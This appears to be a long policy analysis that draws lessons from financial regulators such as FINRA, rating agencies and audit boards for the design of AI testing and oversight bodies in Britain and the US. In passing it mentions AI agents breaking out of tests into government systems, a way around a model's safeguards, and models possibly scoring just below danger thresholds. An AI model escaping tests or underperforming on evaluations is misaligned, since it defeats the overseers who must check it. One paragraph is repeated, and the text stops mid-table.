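The board grades each recipient on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant, with separate grades for adequate and inadequate explanations for not complying. Most recipients usually get one of the top two grades. Like the NTSB's count of adopted recommendations, these grades come from the body that made the recommendations. Recipients can also meet many of the recommendations just by submitting a report or changing a procedure.

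The board has had less success when its advice was politically awkward. In 2011 it recommended that every member state put somebody in charge of monitoring risks across its financial system and pass the necessary law by mid-2013. Most countries complied within a few years, but Italy did not set up its committee until about the start of 2024. In 2016 the board publicly warned eight countries about their housing markets, where prices and mortgage debts were rising together. By 2019 it thought six of the eight had still not done enough, and it moved from warnings to recommendations.

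Three years is a long time for those governments to have only partly acted on a public warning. They might have done even less without the warnings, but this can't be tested because no country can be observed both with and without one.

### Do stronger committees act more?

Many other countries created financial stability committees after the crisis. Rochelle Edge of the Federal Reserve and Nellie Liang, then at the Brookings Institution, collected data on 58 countries, which Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability* summarises. Forty-one had a committee of several agencies, but only two of the committees could set policy directly and only 11 could tell an agency to comply or explain why not. At least 28 could do neither, though most could call a meeting and discuss the risks.

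Edge and Liang concluded that countries had cared more about politics than about getting things done. Governments tended to give the finance ministry a prominent role and avoided giving more power to central banks that were already strong and independent. Legislators deciding where to house an AI monitor could easily make the same choice, creating a council that seats every interested department but requires none of them to act.

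The researchers then tested whether a committee's structure predicted use of the countercyclical capital buffer. The buffer is a good test because it became available in many countries at about the same time, and because raising it means asking banks for more capital while business is good. After allowing for how fast credit was growing and how badly each country had suffered in the crisis, they found that countries with stronger committees were more likely to raise the buffer. Their published paper, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), defines a strong committee as one with tools and a process for voting. An earlier draft, *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020), also found that countries used the buffer more when fewer agencies had to agree.

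Countries were even more likely to raise the buffer if the committee or the finance ministry could set it directly, which casts doubt on the idea that distance from politicians makes an institution bolder. Edge and Liang (2019) reported in slides for a Bundesbank conference that the pattern did not hold for central banks. The Federal Reserve, which sets the American buffer and has more legal protection than almost any other agency, left it at zero throughout the long boom before the pandemic.

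One possible reason is that the buffer was a new tool, and an unelected central banker might want a politician's support before first using it. A central bank may also prefer its older tools, such as private supervision of each bank, which this research would not count. And, as with central bank laws, countries choose their own structures, so a government's fear of another crisis may lead to both a strong committee and a higher buffer.

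Raising a buffer is also politically easier than holding back an AI model. Few voters have heard of the buffer, and the banks that must hold it get a year's notice. A finance minister who would gladly approve an increase might act very differently if asked to delay a product that millions of people were waiting for. Even so, the research suggests that legislators should worry at least as much about whether a council can vote and act as about how independent it is from ministers.

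### What AI monitors can borrow from finance

Dangers that build up across many companies are likely in AI too. Suppose ten hospitals each choose a model to help run their computer systems. Each makes a sensible choice, and eight choose the same model. A single flaw could then shut down all eight on the same day, and neither the hospitals nor the developer's testers would be looking for that risk. Finding it requires a list of which hospitals use which models. The Bank of England's committee has already begun to worry about this in finance, where it sees shared technologies and providers tying companies more closely together.

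The OFR's repo collection could be a model for making such a list. Congress gave the office a legal right to the data, so it did not have to persuade each lender to share it. But the office's staff has been shrinking, and a right to data is of little use without people to analyse it.

A council for AI would also face pressure to relax when nothing has gone wrong for a while. In the United States, the council's proposed rules and the cuts to its research office came while officials were describing the financial system as healthy. The British committee lowered capital requirements after a good stress test. An AI monitor could prepare for this pressure by publishing in advance what it would do as models became more capable or more widely used. A tired or optimistic director would then have to reverse the published plan rather than quietly let standards slip. The monitor could also adopt a public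 letter like the Chancellor's, so that voters can read what ministers ask of it.

But finance had big advantages that AI lacks. The American government has had bank examiners since the 1860s, and by 2008 supervisors in rich countries had the legal power to inspect a bank's books and question its managers. The new councils could draw on what existing regulators already knew, although that knowledge had not prevented the crisis. AI has few regulators with anything to share. CAISI and AISI still depend mostly on the companies' consent, and the European AI Office's powers are only a few months old.

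Economists can also learn from past failures. Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia of the International Monetary Fund counted 151 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2017. Economists disagree about what causes a crisis, but they can all check their theories against this list, and the Bank of England's staff can use it to decide how severe a hypothetical recession should be. Nobody has a list of AI catastrophes, so AI testers who invent a disaster scenario have to guess both what it would look like and how likely it is.

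Finally, capital protects a bank against losses that nobody predicted, whether they come from bad mortgages or a pandemic. The committee could therefore do some good without knowing where the next crisis would start. AI has only partial equivalents, such as backup systems that let a hospital keep working when its model fails. These would help with the shared flaw in the eight hospitals, but they would not stop a criminal who had used a model to make a weapon.

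## Industry-funded bodies under public supervision

American brokerage firms fund a private body that writes rules for them, inspects them and punishes them, under the supervision of a federal agency. Since July 2026, several AI executives and some Trump administration officials have wanted to try the same arrangement for AI. It would ease the shortage of money that limits US government testing, because the leading developers could afford to spend far more. The president also could not simply dismiss the body's leaders, which has become a bigger attraction since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

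### How brokers pay for their own overseer

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a nonprofit company registered in Delaware. It oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Since 1983 Congress has generally required brokerage firms to join such a body, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's decisions cannot leave and stay in business.

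FINRA funds its work with fees from member firms, which it sets itself and files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One fee change took effect as soon as FINRA filed it (SEC, 2026), although the SEC can suspend such changes afterwards. FINRA therefore has much more control over its income than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. It accounts for fines separately from its operating budget (FINRA, 2026), which reduces the temptation to fine firms in order to pay its staff.

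FINRA's board has twelve public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), member firms elect seven of the industry governors, in separate contests for small, mid-size and large firms. The board appoints the other three and all the public governors. No voter or politician chooses the public governors, so they are public only in the sense that they do not work for the industry. The board's chair, Scott Curtis, is an executive at the brokerage Raymond James.

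FINRA's examiners go through firms' records and visit risky firms more often. If they find a violation, enforcement staff can settle the case or take it to a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, the D.C. Circuit objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits, and that the firm might close before the review was finished. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 another federal court rejected a broader challenge from Alpine.

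The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can also rewrite them. FINRA is therefore effectively a regulator, and the SEC is a second regulator above it.

#### A board that wants more industry governors

Some critics think FINRA is too easy on the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. Kahn also cites SLCG, a consultancy that found at least 13 firms that deserved FINRA's new "restricted" label for risky brokers, although FINRA had not applied it to any firm in the label's first year. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding misconduct, but it based its list on public records that others can check.

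The best-documented failure happened under FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had not properly investigated its dealers and that they had too much influence over its work. The SEC made the NASD give outsiders a much larger role in its governance.

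FINRA now wants to undo part of that remedy. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The proposal would also let the industry hold majorities on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff make its enforcement decisions. Both points have some force, but the NASD's conflict also came from its members funding the organization and helping to run it, as FINRA's members still do.

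Christie and Schultz caught the Nasdaq dealers because anyone could study the prices. An AI overseer would need to publish enough about its tests for outsiders to notice a similar pattern, such as models that keep scoring just below a danger threshold.

### The plans of July 2026

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as "frontier-class". It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

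Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anybody could deploy it in the United States, which would turn the body from a monitor into a regulator. Hassabis also suggested that it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

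Hassabis's plan would let the companies help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. This order makes sense because the companies have most of the expertise. But the early tests might determine which risks people think are worth measuring, and the companies would have the most influence at that stage.

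Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for making the reviews compulsory.

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints the story, describes companies' frustration with the administration's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hackers. The plan would let both industries help set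 the standards.

#### Who would have supervised it

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the new body would report to the SEC. In September Gadinis wrote that the Treasury wanted it to report to a Treasury official, but gave no source. Bloomberg's account is better evidence for the July version of the plan because it came from people who knew about the plan. Gadinis may have been describing a later version, or may have been thinking of Bessent's role in the drafting. The president could dismiss the supervisor whether the body reported to the SEC or to a Treasury official.

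Bloomberg could not establish what the SEC would do, how the government would fund the body, or which tests the body would run. The SEC knows a lot about supervising self-regulatory organisations, but it lacks the expertise and cleared staff to judge how useful a model would be to hackers or bomb-makers. Another agency could be the supervisor instead, as in the similar arrangements Congress has used for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes building the supervisor around the testers at CAISI, as the US testing center was then called, and keeping it in the Commerce Department.

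#### Where the plan stands

The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it internally, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) also reported on 28 August, in *US still pinning down AI approach*, that progress on the order had stopped. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that Bessent told AI companies that month that the government would not be their "liability shield". An official seal of approval might shield companies from liability if they could show it to a jury after an accident.

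By late October, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and knows FINRA well, which might help the idea's chances. Hassabis had told Axios that he wanted the body working by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). As of early December, the administration had not created it.

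### The agencies that rated bad mortgages AAA

Critics of industry funding often point to credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, a bank that packaged thousands of mortgages into a security usually paid an agency to rate it. The bank could show the same security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the most favorable rating. Pension funds relied on the rating but had no say in which agency produced it.

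The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, called the rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" in its 2011 report. It found that from 2000 to 2007 Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. Only six private-sector American companies had that rating in early 2010. In 2006 Moody's gave it to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. Rating such complex securities brought in 44% of its revenue in 2006, up from 33% in 2000.

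The figures reflect error as well as bias. Moody's used poor models, and few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country at once. An agency with no financial interest would have made some of the same mistakes, but it would have had less reason to keep using a convenient model after doubts arose.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider these agencies the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The comparison fits today's private testers, whom a developer can choose and later replace, but it fits a single compulsory body less well because a developer could not switch to a more lenient evaluator.

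FINRA can offend one brokerage without endangering its budget, but a single AI body funded by a few developers could not. If five developers each provided a fifth of the money and membership was voluntary, the body would lose 20% of its income when one left. Compulsory fees would remove that threat, but the same few companies would still know the staff well and could lobby together.

Thomas would instead charge the companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, spreading the burden much more widely. However, Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI models, so the body would have to judge models made by some of the companies paying the levy.

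### Two attempts to separate the judge from the money

#### International accounting standards

In 1973, professional accounting bodies founded an organisation in London to write international accounting standards. Gadinis calls it a club, and its members kept their jobs at accounting firms and companies. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed, so in 2001 it became a separate board. Board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

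The veto covers only appointments, so a government cannot use it to block an individual standard. But governments can apply pressure in other ways. In October 2008, while banks were failing, the European Commission was preparing to change an accounting rule for Europe on its own. Within days the board amended the rule, without its usual consultation, so that banks could avoid reporting some losses. The board had become more independent of accounting firms but still needed governments to adopt its standards.

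AI companies might accept a similar reform if a public authority had something they wanted. Thomas suggests that the federal government buy AI only from companies that meet approved standards. A standards board could then insist on independent members before any law compelled companies to join.

#### The audit oversight board

The second reform followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company, in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for checking its accounts and $27 million for other services. In 2002 Congress largely ended the accounting profession's self-regulation and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets.

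Listed companies and brokers fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through a compulsory levy, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the auditors it inspects. The SEC appoints its five full-time members, and only two of them may be certified accountants. The board found that auditors lacked enough evidence to support their conclusions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% of those it inspected in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so these figures overstate how often audits fall short, but a body that was protecting the profession would be unlikely to report rates this high.

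Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so Congress did not remove the original conflict of interest. The board's confidential inspection plans have also leaked. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG learned in advance which of its audits inspectors would examine, partly through people it had hired from the board. KPMG paid $50 million to settle the case in 2019. An AI company could gain a similar advantage by hiring a tester who knew which questions its next model would face.

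The board has also proved easy for the SEC to control. Congress had allowed SEC commissioners to dismiss board members only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection because the president was then thought to need good cause to dismiss the commissioners too. Since then the SEC has replaced most of the board's leadership after each change of party in the White House. Clayton's SEC chose an entirely new board in 2017, and later commissions removed the chairman in 2021 and forced out another in 2025.

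In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but Senate rules kept the provision out of the budget bill. The board still existed in 2026, with a new chairman and three other new members. The SEC had approved a budget about 9% smaller than the year before and roughly halved the chairman's salary.

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses its leaders | Who can overrule it |
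|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Member firms | Member firms elect seven governors, and the board appoints the rest | The SEC, then the courts |
| Rating agencies before 2008 | Mostly the issuers they rated | Their owners | Nobody, on a particular rating |
| International accounting board | A foundation that collects contributions from many countries | The foundation's trustees | Each country decides whether to use its standards |
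| US audit oversight board | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy | The SEC | The SEC, then the courts |

### Designs for AI

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three separately funded parts to prevent companies' money from influencing the definition of "safe". Only neutral money would pay for writing the standards. Companies would pay for testing equipment and software that every evaluator could use, so that results were comparable. Institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. For example, RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, might work with a civil liberties group.

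They would also put funding and access to models in the same multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This is a good way to protect a monitor that fears losing access after an unwelcome report. But somebody has to supply the neutral money, and if Congress did so each year, politicians could punish the standards writers by cutting their budget. Involving RAND would also add a dependence on government, because much of its income comes from government contracts.

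Gadinis relies more on procedure. Many AI companies already have internal safety rules, and Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, but no independent body checks whether companies follow their rules. Under this proposal, an independent board would write a standard, and outside auditors would verify that each company complied. This could start quickly because auditors can check whether a meeting took place even when scientists disagree about how to measure danger. But because the audits would check procedure, a company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. Auditors would need to examine some of the tests as well as the paperwork.

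California has moved in this direction. Its frontier AI law gives large developers 15 days to report serious incidents. Gadinis wrote in mid-September 2026 that the state had registered inspectors the week before, but asked what standard they were supposed to inspect against. Registration can keep out unqualified inspectors and give the state a way to punish dishonest ones, but it does not by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient inspector, as banks did with rating agencies.

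#### Letting somebody else pick the evaluator

The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a federal clearing house that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from participating companies and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would no longer need to please a developer to get its next contract.

The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never introduced the system. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides better evidence, from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund,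 and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. Repeating a pollution reading is also much simpler than repeating an AI test, which might take weeks and require a secure building. Still, this is stronger evidence than most of what people cite about independence, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. A clearing house for AI could copy the repeat checks as well as the assignments.

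The weakness of the Federation's plan is that joining would be voluntary. A careless developer could stay out, pay nothing and avoid an auditor it had not chosen. The plan would therefore work better if hospitals, insurers or government buyers refused to accept any other kind of audit.

### Does a private body escape the president?

Thomas accepts that, after *Slaughter*, a president can control any federal supervisor, so independence would have to come from the private body's board. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and each new one would need majority support from both groups. The supervisor could veto candidates but not appoint them.

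This structure would protect a monitor from some of what happened at CAISI. A commerce secretary could not drop the director after four days, leave the job to an acting head or order a pause in reports by email. The body could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, Thomas's benchmark, without asking Congress for an exception.

But a president could still influence the body through its supervisor. Thomas would have the supervising agency approve the body's budget, rewrite its rules and punish it for neglecting its duties. He would limit these powers by requiring public comment and reasons that a court could review. Otherwise, the agency could threaten in a private meeting to reject next year's budget. With these safeguards, a president who disliked a report might need months to change the rule allowing its publication, and the report would probably be out by then.

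FINRA's latest request shows how easily a board can lose its independence. The SEC, whose members the president can dismiss, will decide whether the industry gets its majority. Congress could protect an AI body from such a change by requiring a public majority on its board by law. That law would also have to make membership compulsory and protect developers from antitrust suits when they cooperate on safety. An executive order could create a voluntary version, but the next president could revoke the order.

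A court might also object that a private board has too much power. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law through people who were not appointed as the Constitution requires. His organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, is making this argument in another case. If it won, Congress could fix the problem for an AI body by having the president appoint its governors, but the president could then also dismiss them. A private body that only tested models and published the results would be safer from this objection because it would not enforce anything.

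Even if the board were secure, a president's officials could still pressure the companies that fund it, as the Commerce Department pressured Anthropic in June 2026. An industry governor whose company needed an export licence might hesitate to vote for publishing a report that embarrassed the White House. And if the president and the companies both wanted a launch to go ahead, the independent governors would have to resist both.

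*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (Steele, 2026) would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role and keep them under public oversight. In the United States, the president's appointees will usually provide that oversight. California's register is an exception because state officials do not answer to the president, though the Federal Trade Commission has already claimed that federal law can override some state AI laws.

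## The designs now proposed for AI

While Treasury officials were working on an industry-funded body, legislators in London and Washington were proposing public bodies. Most of these proposals are still recommendations or drafts. They differ most over whether ministers, a regulator, the courts or the developers should decide how much danger is acceptable.

### Britain's two committees

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has eleven members from three parties, called for a statutory regulator separate from AISI. It also called for powers that nobody in Britain has, including the power to halt a model's release. Its other proposals were outside checks on companies' safety claims, controls on how companies use unreleased models internally, and better protection for whistleblowers.

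The committee argued that safety rules would help AI spread. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But it thought people would be reluctant to use AI they didn't trust. It also thought that trust had been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and got into government systems. If so, ministers who want growth have a reason to accept a regulator.

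Under the committee's plan, the government, answerable to Parliament, would still make the most important choice: which risks are acceptable. This resembles the arrangement for embryo research, except that ministers, not Parliament, would decide. It does better on Tucker's tests than letting a regulator choose its own goal. However, a minister could help a favoured company without overruling the regulator, by loosening the limit for every model. The law could make that harder by requiring ministers to publish each change, with reasons, before it took effect.

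The committee doubted that any single measure would be enough. It also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, remedies for people harmed by AI, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Britain needs the convention because most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, which the committee considers outside British jurisdiction.

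Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had proposed a regulator with a much wider job. The committee had held ten hearings and was mostly concerned with systems already in use, such as software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline or recognises faces in public places. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), describes a single independent body that would hear people's concerns, monitor harm, write codes of practice and punish companies.

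High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. The regulator could also withdraw systems from the market, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The committee would ban the development of systems powerful enough to cause widespread harm and escape human control.

A single regulator would be easier for the public to find. At present, a job applicant turned down by a computer program may not know whether to complain to the data protection regulator or the equality regulator. But a single regulator that received thousands of such complaints might neglect frontier models, because people do not complain about unreleased models.

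#### The government's answer

The government has not committed to either regulator. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, it said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair only that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

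Narayan was blunter at Labour's conference, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer who copies unlicensed work risks being sued by the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over how Stability AI had trained an image generator, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

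Burnham took a more urgent tone on 30 November, when *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by him, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Its remit therefore combines promotion with safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission's did. Cabinet committees also meet in private.

Burnham also wants an international agreement that would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. He suggested at the hearing that these experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript that Byrne, the business committee's chair, posted online (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted a lot of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

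At the same hearing, Burnham read from the letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The letter is good evidence that a government unit can give a prime minister an alarming general warning and see it published within a day. But the passages he read out contained no accusation against any particular company and supported an initiative he was about to launch, and AISI published the letter because he asked it to.

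The Budget provided another £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier models and protecting schools, hospitals and councils from cyberattacks. Ministers are also seeking power to inspect AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Burnham suspected that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and he promised a review of whether the bill should also cover government services.

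The government normally answers select committees within two months, so its reply to the business committee is due in January 2027.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The campaign group ControlAI would make AISI itself the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. It called this regulator independent and placed it under the science and technology department, which Burnham has since abolished. A regulator can be independent and still sit under a department, since many statutory bodies have a sponsoring department.

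The best argument for combining testing and regulation is that experts are scarce and launches come quickly. AISI has little more than 100 technical specialists. A separate regulator would have to compete for the same people, and might need a week to understand a finding that the testers already understood. Two bodies could also blame each other for a disaster. Divided responsibility led to confusion over horse meat in 2013.

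Britain already combines testing and enforcement for vaccines. The medicines regulator has its own laboratory, and manufacturers generally cannot sell a batch of vaccine until the laboratory has certified it. The laboratory's scientists use established tests and can compare each batch with a reference sample, but AI testers have no reference sample of a safe model.

The case for separation is that legal consequences would change the tests. If a poor result could stop a launch, the developer's lawyers would contest it in detail, and testers might avoid a new and revealing test because it was harder to defend in court. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Even a law that makes a company hand over its model can't easily make the engineers say which parts of it worry them.

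*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, and as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness described AISI as complementing existing regulators because it understands models in more depth. According to SCL, the Labour government's earlier plan for a statute was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so even a statutory AISI might have had no power to compel them.

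A separate tester can also withdraw a flawed result more easily, because it has not issued a regulatory order based on that result. While AI tests are immature, this advantage probably outweighs the cost of running two bodies. If the bodies are separate, the law would need to require the tester to send any serious finding to the regulator immediately, and allow the regulator to order more tests.

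The law would then need to make the tester send any serious finding to the regulator at once, and let the regulator order more tests.

### The American bills

In September, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were drafting a bill that would let the US government block the release of certain unsafe models. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters story that relied on Senate aides and other unnamed sources for its account of the talks.

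The senators had published no text by mid-September. They were still discussing how much power the government should have, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The draft would also override state AI laws.

A developer could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. This would protect companies from unfair decisions, but it would not help the public if the government allowed the release of a dangerous model, because American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act. The president can probably dismiss whoever would hold the power to block a release. The draft therefore offers more protection against an overcautious president than against one who wants a model released.

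The government can already stop some models without such a law, as it showed with Anthropic in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) cites Anthropic's explanation that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Commerce Department lifted its controls later that month. A law that required written reasons and allowed an appeal could limit this power as well as extend it.

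Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the Kill Switch Act in July with a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day if it had no way to shut its model down, and up to $20 million a day if it ignored an order. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so it could afford to disobey for a while.

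The federal cybersecurity agency, which is part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the act covered. Officials could therefore make the power very broad or nearly useless without another vote in Congress.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would explain whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage.

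The developer would also explain the thresholds it had used to judge that risk. Publishing them lets outsiders criticise a lax threshold, but the company still decides first how much danger is acceptable. The British business committee would give that decision to ministers. Breaking the draft's safety requirements could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

Trahan's office said the draft would create federal standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection that state attorneys general could enforce. Most states elect their attorneys general, and no president can dismiss them, so giving them this power is an unusual way around the *Slaughter* ruling. But for three years the draft would also override state laws on how companies develop AI, including parts of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans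 for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

In September, Cruz stopped another bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board. President Trump is an obstacle to all the American plans, since he has rejected any guardrail except a strong president. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

### The proposals part by part

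The table compares these proposals with what the British government is doing now.

| Part | British government now | Commons business committee | Human rights committee | Senate draft | Great American AI Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | AISI tests models and advises ministers | Regulates frontier AI, while AISI tests | Regulates all AI and hears concerns | Blocks unsafe models | Sets standards for safety frameworks and audits | Shuts models down in emergencies |
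| Home | Cabinet Office | New statutory body | New independent statutory body | Undecided | Federal law, with state enforcement | Department of Homeland Security |
| Who dismisses the head | The government | Ministers, unless the act limits them | Ministers, unless the act limits them | Probably the president | Voters, for most state attorneys general | The president |
| Funding | Ministers allocate it | Parliament would have to settle it | Parliament would have to settle it | Congress | State budgets, for state enforcement | Congress |
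| Access | Voluntary | Legal power to obtain models | Approval needed for high-risk systems | Undecided | Developers' own frameworks, plus audits | Companies must be able to shut models down |
| Publication | AISI publishes a selection, and ministers can stop it | Companies must report incidents | Companies must disclose significant uses of AI | Undecided | Developers publish their frameworks | None announced |
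| Power to act | None over releases | Restrict or halt a release | Refuse approval, punish companies, withdraw systems | Block a release, subject to the courts | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Shutdown orders, with fines of up to $20 million a day |

Under these plans, companies would disclose most of the information. A legal right for testers to publish their own findings has received much less attention than the power to stop a model, although the right to publish would be easier to grant and, in the United States, easier to defend in court.

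### A model that helps attack power grids

A hypothetical case shows how much the design could matter. A British tester receives a new model three weeks before its release. In 6 of 40 attempts with the safeguards off, the model produces a workable plan for disabling part of the electricity grid. The developer runs its own 40 attempts with the safeguards on, gets no workable plan, and disputes the finding. Ministers hope the same company will build a large data centre in Britain.

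Four kinds of body might have done the test. The first is a unit within a government department, like AISI, that relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. The second is a statutory body that has a legal right to access models and must publish a safe summary before a model is released, but cannot give orders about the release. The third is a statutory regulator, which has the same right and duty and can also hold a model back. The fourth, based on the FINRA-style plans, is funded by developers and has some of their executives on its board.

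| Design | Who knows at first | Who can suppress the finding | Who can publish it | Who can stop the release | Who answers for an error |
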